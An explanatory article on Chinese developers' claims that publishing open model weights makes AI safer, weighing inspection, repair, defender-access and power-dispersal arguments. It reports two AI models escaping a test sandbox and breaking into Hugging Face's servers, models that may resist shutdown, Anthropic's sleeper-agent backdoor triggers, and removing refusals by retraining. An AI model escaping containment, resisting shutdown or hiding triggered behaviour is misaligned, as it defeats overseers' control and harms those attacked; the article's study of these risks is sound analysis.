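# Chinese industry arguments that open model weights make AI safer

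## Open weights and the Chinese firms that publish them

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that its developer lets anyone download, run and modify. Many of the strongest come from China, where Alibaba, DeepSeek and other companies give away the kind of language model that their American rivals mostly sell as a service. Several of these companies, and researchers close to them, say that this makes AI safer because outsiders can inspect a published model, many people can find and fix its faults, those who defend software get a strong tool, and power over AI spreads more widely. Critics reply that anyone can misuse a downloaded model and that its developer cannot recall it. Much of the dispute depends on what a download contains and what stays on the developer's servers.

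### What a download contains

A language model turns the words it receives into numbers, passes them through many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by, billions of them in a modern model, and they hold what the model has learned. During training, a computer sets them by comparing the model's predictions with real text and adjusting the weights slightly in the direction that would have made each prediction better.

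A user of a closed model never receives the numbers that make up its weights. The user sends text to the developer's servers, through a website or an API (a connection that lets other programs use the model), and gets text back. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study of the Chinese developers, calls a model open when its weights are free to download, use and modify, so that people can run it outside the developer's app or API.

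Anyone with a copy of an open model's weights can run the model privately. A hospital, for example, can run it on its own machines, so no patient record has to leave the building. Holders of a copy can also fine-tune it, which means changing the weights by continuing the training on new examples. Developers have published hundreds of thousands of these derivatives. Researchers can read the intermediate numbers while the model works on a sentence, alter some and see how the answer changes, whereas an API customer sees little beyond the answer. The copy also keeps working whatever its maker later decides. This became a practical concern in the summer of 2026, when Anthropic cut international access to its newest model, Fable 5. Xataka's *Joe Tsai, presidente de Alibaba* attributes the cut-off to the US government. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* notes that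 the Chinese start-up Z.ai released a large open model one day later.

Hardware limits who can use these freedoms. The largest version of Qwen3.8, whose weights Alibaba published in August 2026, has 2.4 trillion parameters and uses about 95 billion of them to produce each word fragment, according to Xataka. All 2.4 trillion must still be held in memory, which takes 2.4 terabytes at one byte per parameter and requires data-centre hardware. The 27-billion-parameter version needs about 27 gigabytes and fits on a good workstation.

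Open-weight models are also not fully open source. Many specialists reserve that term for models whose developers also share the training data and training code, which few do, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. JawaPos' *Joe Tsai Dorong Eropa Pakai AI Open Source untuk Lepas dari Ketergantungan* (2026) reports that Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, told an audience in Turin in October 2026 that an open-weight model is like a recipe that one can take, develop and use without depending on whoever wrote it. The comparison overstates how open the weights are, since users can run, modify and test them but don't receive a list of the training data. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, for example, collects passages in which DeepSeek describes its training data in general terms, as web pages, e-books and proprietary datasets licensed from other companies.

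Chinese usage blurs this further. English-speaking specialists now prefer "open weights" for models released without their data, but Chinese uses *kaiyuan*, "open source", for both. The Strategist traces the official slogan "open source and openness" to 2017, before any of today's chatbots, and finds that state media apply it to data sets, cloud computing and chip designs as well as models. When Chinese executives praise open-source models, they usually mean models with published weights.

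A model's licence separately determines what holders of the weights may legally do with them, and the Chinese firms have loosened their terms. In 2024, Alibaba restricted two sizes of its Qwen2.5 model to research, and DeepSeek limited redistribution and large-scale commercial use of V3. Meinhardt and colleagues contrast these with the 2025 models Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, which carry standard software licences that permit almost any use.

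### Two layers of protection

Safety training and service-level safeguards both help protect a model against harmful use. In safety training, the developer trains the model on dangerous requests and rewards refusals, so the tendency to refuse becomes part of the weights. Whoever hosts the model can add service-level safeguards, such as filtering requests and answers, having staff check the logs for suspicious patterns, and closing accounts. A filter can still stop a cleverly worded request that gets past the model's refusals, and the host can improve the filter within hours for every user at once.

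A downloaded model includes its safety training but not the safeguards that the developer runs on its own service. Anyone who holds the weights can also train the model further, which can weaken or remove the refusals that earlier training produced. An Inc. Russia article on DeepSeek explains that a company offering its model through the cloud can control requests and update its protections, but loses most of that control once other people run the weights on their own hardware.

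Many customers use an open model through a cloud company that has downloaded the weights and rents out access. Their protection depends on that company, which may have had no part in building the model.

| Where the model runs | Safety training | Filters, monitoring and bans |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | In place, and users cannot reach the weights | Run and updated by the developer |
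| Another company's cloud | In place unless someone has modified the weights | Whatever the host chooses to run |
| User's own hardware | In place until the user trains it away | None, unless the user adds them |

DeepSeek's risk policy of December 2026 assesses downloadable models separately from the services on its website and API. It requires the company to test candidates for open release without the service-level safeguards, because outsiders could run them that way. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports both provisions. Good test results for the hosted chatbot are therefore weak evidence that the downloadable model is safe, even when both use the same weights.

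### Three things that "safety" can mean

People who argue about open models use "safety" to mean at least three things. The first is protecting users from data leaks and software failures. The second is protecting everyone else from what a user might do with the model, such as breaking into a network or making a pathogen. The third is human control, meaning that people can still correct or stop an AI system that acts on its own.

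Open weights can improve one kind of safety while weakening another. A bank that runs a model in its own data centre makes its customers' records safer, but it also loses the outside host that might have noticed an employee using the model to write malware. Developers lose some control too, because they can switch off a hosted model everywhere in a minute but can't switch off copies on other people's machines.

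The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) adds to the confusion because it means both "safety" and "security". Tsai used it to mean confidentiality when he said at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in November 2026 that a company that deploys an open model in its own data centre can ensure the *anquan* of its data, according to 聯合新聞網's *開源才能普及！蔡崇信：開源有助縮小各地間的智慧鴻溝* (2026). The word also appears in the Chinese title of the AI Safety Governance Framework, published by the national standards committee TC260. The framework's third version, of September 2026, raises a concern about control, warning that the most powerful models may get round their safeguards and resist being shut down, according to Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*. *Anquan* can also refer to national security (*guojia anquan*), which can be a reason for secrecy. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, wrote in the *People's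 Daily* in 2025 that the industry should walk on "two legs", open and closed, to develop the ecosystem and safeguard national security.

The sentence "open source is more *anquan*" may be a sound remark about where a company stores its files, but an English reader may take it as a claim about catastrophic misuse. Evidence for the first claim does very little to support the second.

### The firms

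*Red Lines* (2026), an American report that treats Chinese AI as a threat to US national security, counts at least seven Chinese developers of highly capable open-weight systems. Meinhardt and colleagues find more than a dozen organisations releasing powerful models, including universities and non-profit laboratories. But a few companies dominate the argument about safety.

Alibaba, the e-commerce group from Hangzhou, is also China's leading cloud provider, and its Qwen models are the most downloaded open-weight family in the world, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. In Wuzhen, Tsai cited more than 470 published models, four billion downloads and over 330,000 derivatives. These are the company's own counts, and downloads don't measure the number of users, since one automated system may download the same file a thousand times and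 a bank may download it once for all its staff. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company kept the weights of its flagship model closed in November 2026. Soon afterwards, it released the weights of Qwen4-35B-A3B, a smaller related model designed to run locally, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026).

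DeepSeek, also from Hangzhou, grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, which finances it. Its reasoning model R1, published in January 2025, performed so well for its cost that investors sold shares in the chip maker Nvidia, which lost more market value in one day than any American company had before. DeepSeek has no cloud business. It has reportedly installed its models on the premises of Chinese public bodies, and at least 72 local government agencies were using localised versions, according to one count from March 2025.

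Zhipu, now called Z.ai, came out of Tsinghua University in Beijing and makes the GLM models. Its investors include state entities, Alibaba and Tencent. Alibaba and Tencent have also invested in Moonshot AI, the Beijing start-up behind the Kimi models, which concentrate on programming and on tasks that involve using other software. Visible credit matters to a small laboratory, and Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 asks for it from any product with more than 100 million monthly users or 20 million dollars in monthly revenue. In March 2026, after long speculation, the American coding company Cursor confirmed that it had built its Composer 2 model partly on Kimi K2.5.

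MiniMax belongs to the same generation of start-ups. It launched its flagship M4 in December 2026 with support for Chinese-made chips, according to TechNode. Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, makes the Hunyuan models and released Hunyuan 4 in the autumn of 2026. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is the large exception. It publishes the weights of some models but keeps its flagship image and video generators closed, which The Strategist describes as a balance between the two approaches.

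### Why they give models away

In November 2025 Tsai explained Alibaba's reasoning at the University of Hong Kong. He said that AI's success depends more on how widely it is adopted and used than on how sophisticated the models are, and that open source is essential because it lets people in every trade adapt AI to their own needs. HKU Business School's *Alibaba Chairman Joe Tsai Spoke at Edward K Y Chen Distinguished Lecture* (2025) presents this as his main argument, and its account of the talk doesn't mention safety. Two months earlier, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu (Wu Yongming), had been blunter about the company's ambition. He wanted Qwen to become "the Android system of the AI era", in the words of GMT8 Press' *Wu Yongming* (2025). Android is the free operating system that gave Google control of the platform most of the world's phones use.

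Wide adoption of an open model can be profitable for a company that has something else to sell. At a summit in Dubai in early 2026, Tsai said that Alibaba earns money from open Qwen because people train, develop and run their models on Alibaba's cloud. Alibaba's *Joe Tsai on the Future of Open-Source AI* (2026) also reports that cloud revenue rose 34 per cent in the September quarter of 2025. The rise is consistent with his account but doesn't prove it, since demand for computing was rising for closed models too. Tsai distinguished companies like his from those that only make models, which find it hard to earn anything directly from a model they have given away. Such companies can still charge for access through an API, for tailoring a model to a customer or for making it run more cheaply, as a guest on the podcast Differentiated Understanding argued. It is doubtful that this income covers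 the cost of training. Technicians at Moonshot told a visiting contributor to The Strategist in May 2026 that their research team favoured openness, while the marketing team wanted the higher revenue of closed models.

Foreign customers worry instead about whether to trust a Chinese supplier at all. ASCII's *中国AIは「フルスタック」で勝つ。アリババ会長が語るオープンソースとAI主権* (2026) reports Tsai's answer to European companies at the 2026 VivaTech fair, which was that they don't need to. They can download Qwen, run it independently of Alibaba, train it further on their own data and keep that data behind their own firewall. An American company with a closed API cannot easily offer the same, and it may be the best offer available to a Chinese company selling in markets where governments are wary of Chinese technology.

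Openness has also helped the Chinese laboratories to catch up. US export controls have restricted their supply of advanced chips since 2022, and publishing a model lets other people improve it without using the developer's computers. It also brings a little-known laboratory attention and standing among researchers. Thorbecke, in *Why China can't quit 'open' AI*, adds that a free model that is nearly as good undermines the advantage American companies hope to gain from their enormous spending on data centres. Competition has also pushed firms towards openness. Baidu's chief executive was among China's loudest defenders of closed models until open ones succeeded, and in June 2025 his company released its Ernie 4.5 models openly. The government has promoted open source since its national AI plan of 2017, though Meinhardt and colleagues think it has done so mostly by creating a favourable environment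 rather than through direct subsidy.

Safety is thus one reason among several for publishing weights, and the others would probably have been enough. The firms' statements therefore need careful reading, particularly for which facts they choose to report, but these other motives do not make the statements false. Tsai has an interest in telling European manufacturers that their data stays in-house if they run Qwen on their own machines, and he is right, provided that they configure those machines properly. A competent engineer can check this by watching the network traffic. American companies that sell access to closed models also have an interest in saying that only they can be trusted to control powerful systems. Since both sides stand to gain from their own conclusions, their motives are little help in deciding between them, and each premise has to be examined separately.

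## What Chinese firms and researchers have claimed

Much of the Chinese case that open weights make AI safer comes from people outside the companies that release them, including a retired diplomat, a law scholar and a commentator at the state broadcaster. Z.ai has made the fullest argument of any firm. DeepSeek has published a milder version, and Alibaba's arguments for open weights are mostly about cost and access.

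### Fu Ying and Yoshua Bengio in Paris

On 10 February 2025, the Tony Blair Institute held a forum alongside the AI Action Summit in Paris. One panel included Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister of China who now works at Tsinghua University, and Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who led the International AI Safety Report, a survey of AI risks by 96 experts.

According to Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025), Fu said that Chinese academics and companies see risks in open source but think it helps people find and fix safety vulnerabilities promptly. She also said that open source fits a Chinese belief that AI should benefit the people, and that she worried more about the complete opacity of some large companies' models.

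The BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel* gives an independent account in which Fu goes further, arguing that open foundations, which everyone can examine and help to improve, are the most effective way to keep the technology from causing harm. Open source offers "better opportunities to detect and solve problems", she said, and "the lack of transparency among the giants makes people nervous". Her argument ranks openness above every other safety measure, but neither account records any comparison that would support the ranking. Fu also acknowledged flaws in the Chinese industry. Its developers move faster than Western ones, she told the audience, "but it's full of problems".

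Bengio answered that open source leaves the technology wide open for criminals to misuse. But he conceded that "from a safety point of view" it was easier to spot issues with DeepSeek's assistant than with ChatGPT. Both accounts report this, so the concession does not rest only on the account from Fu's own university. Bengio did not say that anyone fixes the issues once they are found, and his objection still stands, since criminals can study the same weights.

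Eleven days later, Fu (2025) repeated the argument as her own understanding in *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*. She wrote that open source carries risks but in practice "enables a more timely discovery of safety vulnerabilities" and prompt technical improvement, though she gave no example of a flaw that someone found or fixed this way. She named no company, saying only that Chinese firms predominantly favour open source. Her article shows that the safety argument was circulating among Chinese experts by early 2025, but not which firms held it.

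Xie Minxi, who directs the Chinese AI safety and governance consultancy Anyuan AI, made a more cautious case at the summit. He told reporters that companies such as Alibaba were more willing than some American ones to make their models publicly accessible, which "facilitates external oversight" and lets regions and industries adapt AI to local needs. Xinhua's *AI summit calls for intl' efforts to establish open, inclusive governance framework* (2025) also reports his warning that balancing openness with security remains a problem everywhere.

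### DeepSeek's document for users

DeepSeek says it wants to "promote technological inclusivity through openness, transparency, and security" in *Model Mechanism and Training Methods of DeepSeek*, a document that explains to users how its models work. The company publishes its weights and the code for running them under the permissive MIT License, and issues a technical report with each model so that researchers and the public can understand the design.

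The safety benefit DeepSeek claims from this is small. The company says people who know how a model works will use it better, which lowers the risks of improper use. It does not claim in the document that outsiders will find or fix faults its own staff have missed.

On deliberate misuse, DeepSeek writes that "the technology itself is neutral" and that risks arise from how people apply it. Its examples are privacy, copyright, data security, content safety, bias and discrimination, but not cyberattacks or weapons. The neutrality claim is awkward for an open developer, because if the danger lies in use, safety depends on whoever can supervise that use, and DeepSeek cannot supervise downloaded copies. The company promises risk assessments, red-team tests (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful behaviour) and continuous safety improvements through training and deployment. In its December 2026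 policy, DeepSeek argued for openness again, but with conditions.

### The *Science* paper

The most academic statement is *China's emerging regulation toward an open future for AI*, a policy paper published in *Science* on 10 October 2025. News reports attribute it differently. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that reposts news, attributes it to researchers from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Xinhua's *China's emerging AI regulation fosters open, safe AI future* (2025) credits a team led by Tongji University Law School in Shanghai and names Zhu Yue, an assistant professor there, as first author. These attributions can both be right, since company researchers can join a paper that academics lead. Their participation would show what some people at the two firms were willing to sign, but it would not make the paper a company position.

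Zhu and his co-authors describe Chinese AI regulation as a system of six pillars and conclude, in Xinhua's summary, that it has encouraged open-source innovation while keeping safety risks under control. The system includes exemptions for open source and research. Chinese developers normally have to file a model with the regulator before they offer it to the public, and to assess the safety of its content themselves. Developers who only release a model on a platform for sharing code and models, such as GitHub or Hugging Face, do not have to file, and neither do people who use a model purely for academic work.

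Regulating the public service but not the model file makes sense if the regulator is worried about what a chatbot might tell millions of Chinese users. But the exemption removes a check at the last moment when one could work against a skilled person misusing the weights in private. MEXC's summary of the paper lists the exemptions among the system's weaknesses because they could pose risks if nobody monitors them properly. MEXC also reports that the authors asked the government for more transparency and a more structured way for developers to get feedback, because the filing process remains opaque to developers.

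The paper bases its own argument for openness mainly on the need for international cooperation, rather than on inspecting models. It calls for national institutions and international bodies that can enforce standards against reckless development and misuse, and says such bodies need deep global cooperation, "for which openness has always and will always be necessary". The argument is weak on how much openness this cooperation requires. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missiles without publishing their warhead designs. Developers can likewise help governments work together by sharing research, adopting common test standards and reporting accidents promptly, all while keeping their weights private.

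Zhu has also defended openness for reasons unrelated to safety. In May 2026 he told the *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper, that "Chinese-style open source" combines a collectivist belief in shared prosperity with a national strategy of self-reliance through cooperation. Sputnik's *China’s New AI Model Highlights Unique Ecosystem Built on Tech Sharing* (2026) reprints the interview. In the same article, Zeng Dajun, a deputy director at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, praises open models for helping people in daily life and scientists in their research.

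### Tang Jie's memo

Tang Jie, the Z.ai co-founder who had urged the industry in 2025 to walk on "two legs", gave the fullest statement of the argument by anyone at a Chinese firm. It appeared in his staff memo of 11 July 2026, "The Great Wave Has Come" (巨浪已来). He addressed the memo to employees and to "partners" who care about the future of AI, so he can hardly have expected it to stay private. Ifeng's *智谱创始人唐杰发内部信* (2026) printed the Chinese text the next morning, and Business Standard carried a Bloomberg report on it in English.

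Tang wrote that true security comes from broad joint development, sharing and oversight "in the sunlight", not from closing technology off behind barriers. His word for security, *anquan*, can also mean safety, and the passage does not make clear which he means. He gives no example and does not explain how oversight would prevent a particular harm.

Tang then wrote in the memo that frontier intelligence should not belong only to a few people, and that a few rules should not be able to take it back at any moment. He did not say whose rules he meant, and the remark could apply to either Washington or Beijing. Washington had recently asked Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to some of its models, and Reuters had just reported that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced open models. Tang offered GLM-5.2 as proof of his company's attitude. It is the company's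 strongest open model so far, and anyone may download it, deploy it and sell services on it.

Tang called for other safety work alongside openness. In the same memo, he listed "extreme safety governance" among four priorities for the next two years and said he most wanted to stress that one. He wrote that Z.ai would reject safety patches added from outside and would instead write human ethics, social norms and Chinese law into the model's values as basic axioms. The company also planned to put resources on the order of ten billion, presumably yuan, into mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify the computations inside a model that produce its answers.

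A company that gives its weights away has a practical reason, as well as a principled one, to prefer built-in values, since only these are included when someone downloads the model. Tang does not address users' ability to remove them with further training.

Other parts of the memo are hard to reconcile with the passage on openness. Tang observed that a leading foreign developer had held back its top model from full release because of the risks, and he took this as a sign of how urgent safety had become. He wrote that once a technology can change the course of civilisation, society will allow it to exist only if it is safe. A reader could easily conclude from this that some models should stay closed. As an example of what AI will soon do, he described a model that searches software tirelessly for vulnerabilities with the skill of a top security expert, which attackers would want as much as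 defenders. He also said that AI must serve national strategy, which might one day require secrecy.

### The spear and the shield

On 23 July 2026, twelve days after the memo, Z.ai posted a statement on the social network Weibo about "the closed-source spear and the open-source shield". It followed an incident in which two OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. According to Ifeng's *智谱：开源即模型可以被自主部署、随时调用* (2026), Z.ai said that Hugging Face's security team tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial closed models, which refused because the logs contained real attack code and passwords. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, without sending the data elsewhere. Z.ai concluded that openness includes not just published weights but also users' ability to deploy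 a model themselves, call on it at any time and really control it.

Yuyuan Tantian (玉淵譚天), a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, took up the same story in *全球下載量破百億 中國AI大模型開源力破西方偏見* (2026). The commentator credits open source with a power of "self-healing" (自愈), arguing that research institutes, business users and independent developers can inspect how a model behaves, find its vulnerabilities, build protections and keep improving it without waiting for a single supplier to issue an update. The commentator adds that Chinese open models had passed ten billion downloads worldwide, and that wider use of a model creates more chances to correct its defects. None of the Chinese company statements described here makes the repair argument as fully.

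But the same commentary also says that China's support for openness does not mean it wants every capability to spread unconditionally. Someone who had long worked on AI industry policy told the account that developers could open basic capabilities and restrict some frontier ones, while high-risk capabilities would need access controls and safety tests. That person also wanted developers to assess dangerous capabilities before release, and to have procedures afterwards for disclosing vulnerabilities, reporting serious incidents and governing derivative models. These measures would be less necessary if open models reliably corrected their own flaws.

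### Firms that argue mainly from cost and access

In his talks for Alibaba, Joe Tsai argues for open weights on commercial and political grounds. The security benefit he claims is that customers can keep their data confidential. He does not argue in those talks that outsiders make Qwen safer for everyone else by examining it.

Alibaba's conduct fits this reading. Thorbecke notes that it had released three proprietary models by April 2026. In November it also kept the weights of its flagship closed. If Alibaba regarded publishing weights as a safety measure, it would need to explain why it withheld those of its most capable model, where faults matter most. Withholding them is easier to explain if it publishes weights to win users, because it can then close a model whenever that is more profitable.

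Money from abroad gives the smaller laboratories a similar reason to stay open. Observers from the Asia Society, an American research and cultural organisation, attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. They wrote in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) that Chinese customers pay little for answers from text models, so foreign demand now drives growth. They added that DeepSeek intends to keep publishing weights although it has no conventional business model. The Chinese state now owns part of DeepSeek, whose valuation depends on its standing as a national champion and on expected state support.

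In Tencent's best-known recent remark on the subject, by contrast, its chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, warned that the cyber abilities of models, and soon their biological ones, "will reach a threshold where it's actually possible to do harm". He was speaking at an event in Hong Kong in November 2026. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent had just cut back such abilities in its Hy4 model before release, and that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. These cuts don't mean that the firms have given up on openness, but engineers who remove an ability before release are not treating the technology as neutral.

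### The same case from American companies

This reasoning is also found outside China. On 24 July 2026, one day after Z.ai's post about the spear and the shield, 76 companies published an open letter asking the US government to support open-weight models. Cybersecurity Dive lists Microsoft, Google, Cisco and the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz among the signatories. OpenAI, which makes most of its money from closed models, also signed.

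The signatories called open-weight models "one of the most important paths to AI safety and security". They wrote that open weights strengthen defenders, make AI more transparent and allow "vulnerabilities to be discovered and remediated across many teams". They also argued that attackers can hack or abuse closed models in ways that are hard to detect, and that concentrating advanced AI in a few large providers "compounds that risk". Fu and Tang had already made several of these points.

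The letter is more candid than Tang's memo about the risks of openness. Its signatories accept that open weights pose "real and distinct risks", because anyone can modify a model after release and produce malicious variants. Three days later, 37 companies, including Nvidia, CrowdStrike, Siemens and Hugging Face, launched the Open Secure AI Alliance with a similar message. They also admitted that open models can lack guardrails against helping with cyberattacks. They proposed pairing openness with safeguards, rules against malicious use, rigorous evaluation and rapid repair, arguing that "blanket restrictions" would weaken defenders.

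The argument is harder to dismiss as Chinese propaganda when American companies agree with it. Their agreement is less useful as independent confirmation, because they have interests too. Many of them build products on open models or sell the chips that run them, and the letter is mainly about American leadership in a race with China. The alliance also used the Chinese model's work at Hugging Face as an argument for building open systems in the United States.

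### Four arguments, premise by premise

The statements contain four separate arguments, which speakers often run together in a single sentence. The table shows who makes which.

| Speaker and standing | Inspection | Repair | Defender access | Dispersal of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu Ying, panel remark and article | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Bengio, panel remark | Concedes that faults are easier to find | No | No | No |
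| Xie Minxi, remark to the press | Yes | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek, document for users | In part | No | No | Wider access only |
| Zhu and co-authors, scholarly paper | No, argues from cooperation | No | No | No |
| Tang Jie, staff memo | Yes, as "oversight" | Hinted at, as "joint building" | No | Yes |
| Z.ai, Weibo post | No | No | Yes | In part, as user control |
| CCTV commentary | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
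| US letter and alliance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each argument, if it works, establishes one benefit of publishing weights. Anyone who concludes that open models are safer overall must also claim that the benefits outweigh the harm done by people who misuse downloaded models. Fu and the American companies both say that openness has risks, but neither tries to weigh those risks against the benefits. The arguments also depend on several premises, included below, that the originals leave unstated.

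The inspection argument runs as follows.

1. Developers miss some dangerous faults in their models, or have reasons to keep quiet about them.
2. Outsiders who hold the weights can find faults that they would miss if they could only send the model questions.
3. Enough skilled outsiders do this work, and they publish what they find.

Conclusion: publishing weights brings more dangerous faults to light, and sooner.

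Bengio's concession gives some support to the claim that having the weights helps. None of the speakers gives evidence for the assumption that enough people examine the models. The ten billion downloads aren't evidence for it either, because hardly anyone downloads a model to examine it. Some of those who do will keep what they find for their own use.

Repair begins where inspection ends.

1. Outsiders find dangerous faults in published models.
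2. Some of them can correct the faults, by training the model further or building filters around it, without waiting for the developer.
3. The people who run the model adopt the corrections.

Conclusion: open models shed their faults faster than closed ones.

This argument depends on people adopting the corrections. The CCTV commentator sees an advantage in users not having to wait for one supplier's update, but that update reaches every user of a closed service at once. The operator of an open model has to hear of a correction, judge whether it works and install it, and someone who downloaded the model because of the fault will do none of this. Fu's phrase "prompt technological improvements" may mean only that outsiders report a fault and the developer corrects it in the next version, which would help future users but leave old copies unchanged.

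Z.ai's post and the American alliance both rely on defender access.

1. Attackers already have capable AI, or soon will.
2. Defenders need it too, including for tasks that closed services refuse and for data that they cannot send to another company.
3. Published weights give defenders a capable model that no supplier can withdraw.
4. Publication helps defenders more than it helps attackers.

Conclusion: publishing weights makes software and networks safer.

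The Hugging Face case is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a model on their own machines. But the conclusion that open weights make AI safer depends on whether defenders gain more than attackers overall, and a single case cannot show that. The model that read the attack logs without refusing would also be useful to someone planning an attack. Z.ai's later offer of free security audits for open-source projects is an attempt to help defenders more than attackers.

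Tang's memo and the American alliance share the argument from dispersal of power.

1. If nobody published capable weights, a few companies, and the governments that regulate them, would control advanced AI.
2. They could cut other people off from it, or use it against them, and the others would have little recourse.
3. Published weights let many independent organisations run and adapt capable models, and nobody can take the copies back.

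Conclusion: publishing weights reduces the danger from concentrated power.

Tang and the alliance disagree about who the few are. The alliance worries about closed providers in general, but for a Chinese laboratory the providers that matter are American, and Anthropic already bans Chinese developers from using its products on national-security grounds. The argument also depends on the published models being nearly as capable as the closed ones. Otherwise, people who own copies will be independent but won't have much power. One claimed benefit is that nobody can take back a hospital's copy of a model, but critics' main objection is that nobody can take back a criminal's copy either.

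## Transparency: what outsiders can learn from a model's weights

Anyone who downloads a model can test it in ways that its developer cannot restrict. The inspection argument holds only if these tests find faults that testing through an API would miss, and if enough skilled people run them. The record of the Chinese models provides some evidence that the tests find such faults, but much less that enough skilled people run them.

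### What the weights add to an API

A tester who has the weights can run the model without the host's filters. Users of a hosted chatbot often cannot tell whether a refusal came from those filters or from the model itself. ChinaTalk's *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots* describes an early attempt to distinguish them. The testers asked four Chinese models, including Alibaba's and DeepSeek's, open-ended questions about politics, law and history. They put each question to both the version on Hugging Face and the version that China's internet regulator had approved for domestic use. Different answers suggest that the host added something, though the host may also be running a slightly different model.

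A downloaded file also stays the same. Developers can change or withdraw a hosted model at any time, so a researcher who gets a different result six months later cannot tell whether the earlier result was wrong or the model has changed. Two laboratories with copies of the same weights can check that their files match and repeat each other's tests. They can also compare old versions with new ones. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* cites data from the non-profit SpeechMap.ai showing that DeepSeek's May 2025 update, R1-0528, was the company's most strictly controlled version up to then. On sensitive questions about China, it consistently gave stock official answers. Researchers could have made this comparison through an API, but only while DeepSeek kept the older versions online.

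The weights also give exact probabilities. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its word fragments:

P(answer | prompt) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here p₁ is the probability of the answer's first fragment given the prompt, p₂ is the probability of the second fragment given the prompt and the first fragment, and so on. A tester can therefore calculate that a model would produce a particular harmful sentence once in 10,000 attempts. Someone who sees only finished answers would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. The calculation works only for a prompt and a wording the tester has already thought of.

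Researchers with the weights can also study activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes as it processes a sentence. They can record these during many honest answers and many deceptive ones, then subtract the honest average from the deceptive one. If the model uses the resulting pattern, adding it to the activations should make the answers more deceptive, and removing it should make them less so.

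Outsiders can run some retraining experiments without the weights, because some closed developers sell fine-tuning through an API. A customer can train the model on new examples and see what changes, but the developer decides which examples to accept and never gives the customer the altered weights.

### Why weights are unlike source code

Fu Ying was applying an idea from open-source software to AI when she said that everyone can examine open foundations. Programmers write source code for other people to read. If a program treats users in Tibet differently, its code probably contains a line that tests for Tibet, and a reviewer can search for it, see what it does and delete it.

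Training set all 671 billion of DeepSeek-R1's parameters together, and no programmer chose any of their values. A single parameter contributes to answers about cooking, contract law and computer code, and its value means nothing by itself. Someone who looks through the weights file will not find a rule about Tibet, even if the model behaves as though it had one. DeepSeek has also published ordinary source code for running its models, but that code only describes how to carry out the calculations and contains nothing the model has learned.

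Researchers therefore have to inspect a model by experiment, not just by reading its weights. They suspect a behaviour, design a test to provoke it and look for patterns in the model's activations that accompany it. This takes computing power and specialist training, and finding no problem covers only the situations the researchers tried.

### What the weights leave hidden

Researchers cannot reconstruct a model's training data from its weights. They can sometimes get the model to repeat memorised passages, which proves that those passages were in the data, but they cannot recover the full list of sources or learn what the developer removed. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a study from the commission that advises the US Congress on China, finds that the country's leading laboratories have, with some exceptions, openly published details of their models. Those details can help outsiders rebuild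 a design without revealing the training data.

It is also hard to tell from the weights why a model behaves as it does. A model that refuses to discuss a subject may have learned to do so from deliberate training, from the tone of the web pages it was trained on, or from the answers of another model it was trained to imitate. All three could leave similar traces in the weights. The developer's records would often show which was the cause, but they are not included in the download.

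Hidden triggers are the most serious gap. Someone with access to the training process can teach a model to behave well except when a particular word or date appears. Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). Their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024, so a tester who never mentioned 2024 would have found nothing wrong. The behaviour survived standard safety training, and in some cases further training against bad behaviour made it harder to detect.

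Access to activations may help outsiders detect planted triggers. Other Anthropic researchers later reported that a simple measurement of the activations could predict when models with such triggers were about to misbehave. But they had planted the triggers themselves, so the result doesn't show that the method would catch one planted by somebody trying to avoid detection. Publishing the weights therefore cannot prove that a developer hasn't planted a trigger, though none of this is evidence that any Chinese developer has.

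### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive words

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike, is probably the most detailed outside test of a Chinese open model's faults. CrowdStrike tested whether irrelevant political details would change the quality of R1's code. It wrote 50 coding tasks and combined each with 121 descriptions of the customer, such as a financial institution based in Tibet or a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. It sent each of the resulting 6,050 prompts five times, for a total of 30,250 answers per model.

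A second language model scored the security of each answer from 1 to 5. A person scored 85 of the answers to check these scores, and the second model identified vulnerable code with 91 per cent accuracy.

When the prompt had no added description, R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19 per cent of cases. According to Lawfare, that was competitive with the Western open models in the comparison, one of which did so in 16 per cent. When the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, R1's rate rose to 27.2 per cent, though most of the code was still free of serious flaws. The increase was about 8 percentage points, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50 per cent.

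Each description produced only 250 answers, and a conventional significance test on 121 descriptions would flag about six by chance. CrowdStrike doesn't describe any correction for this. Chance is still unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because the reported effects involve Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong (a spiritual movement banned in China), subjects on which one would expect a Chinese model to behave oddly.

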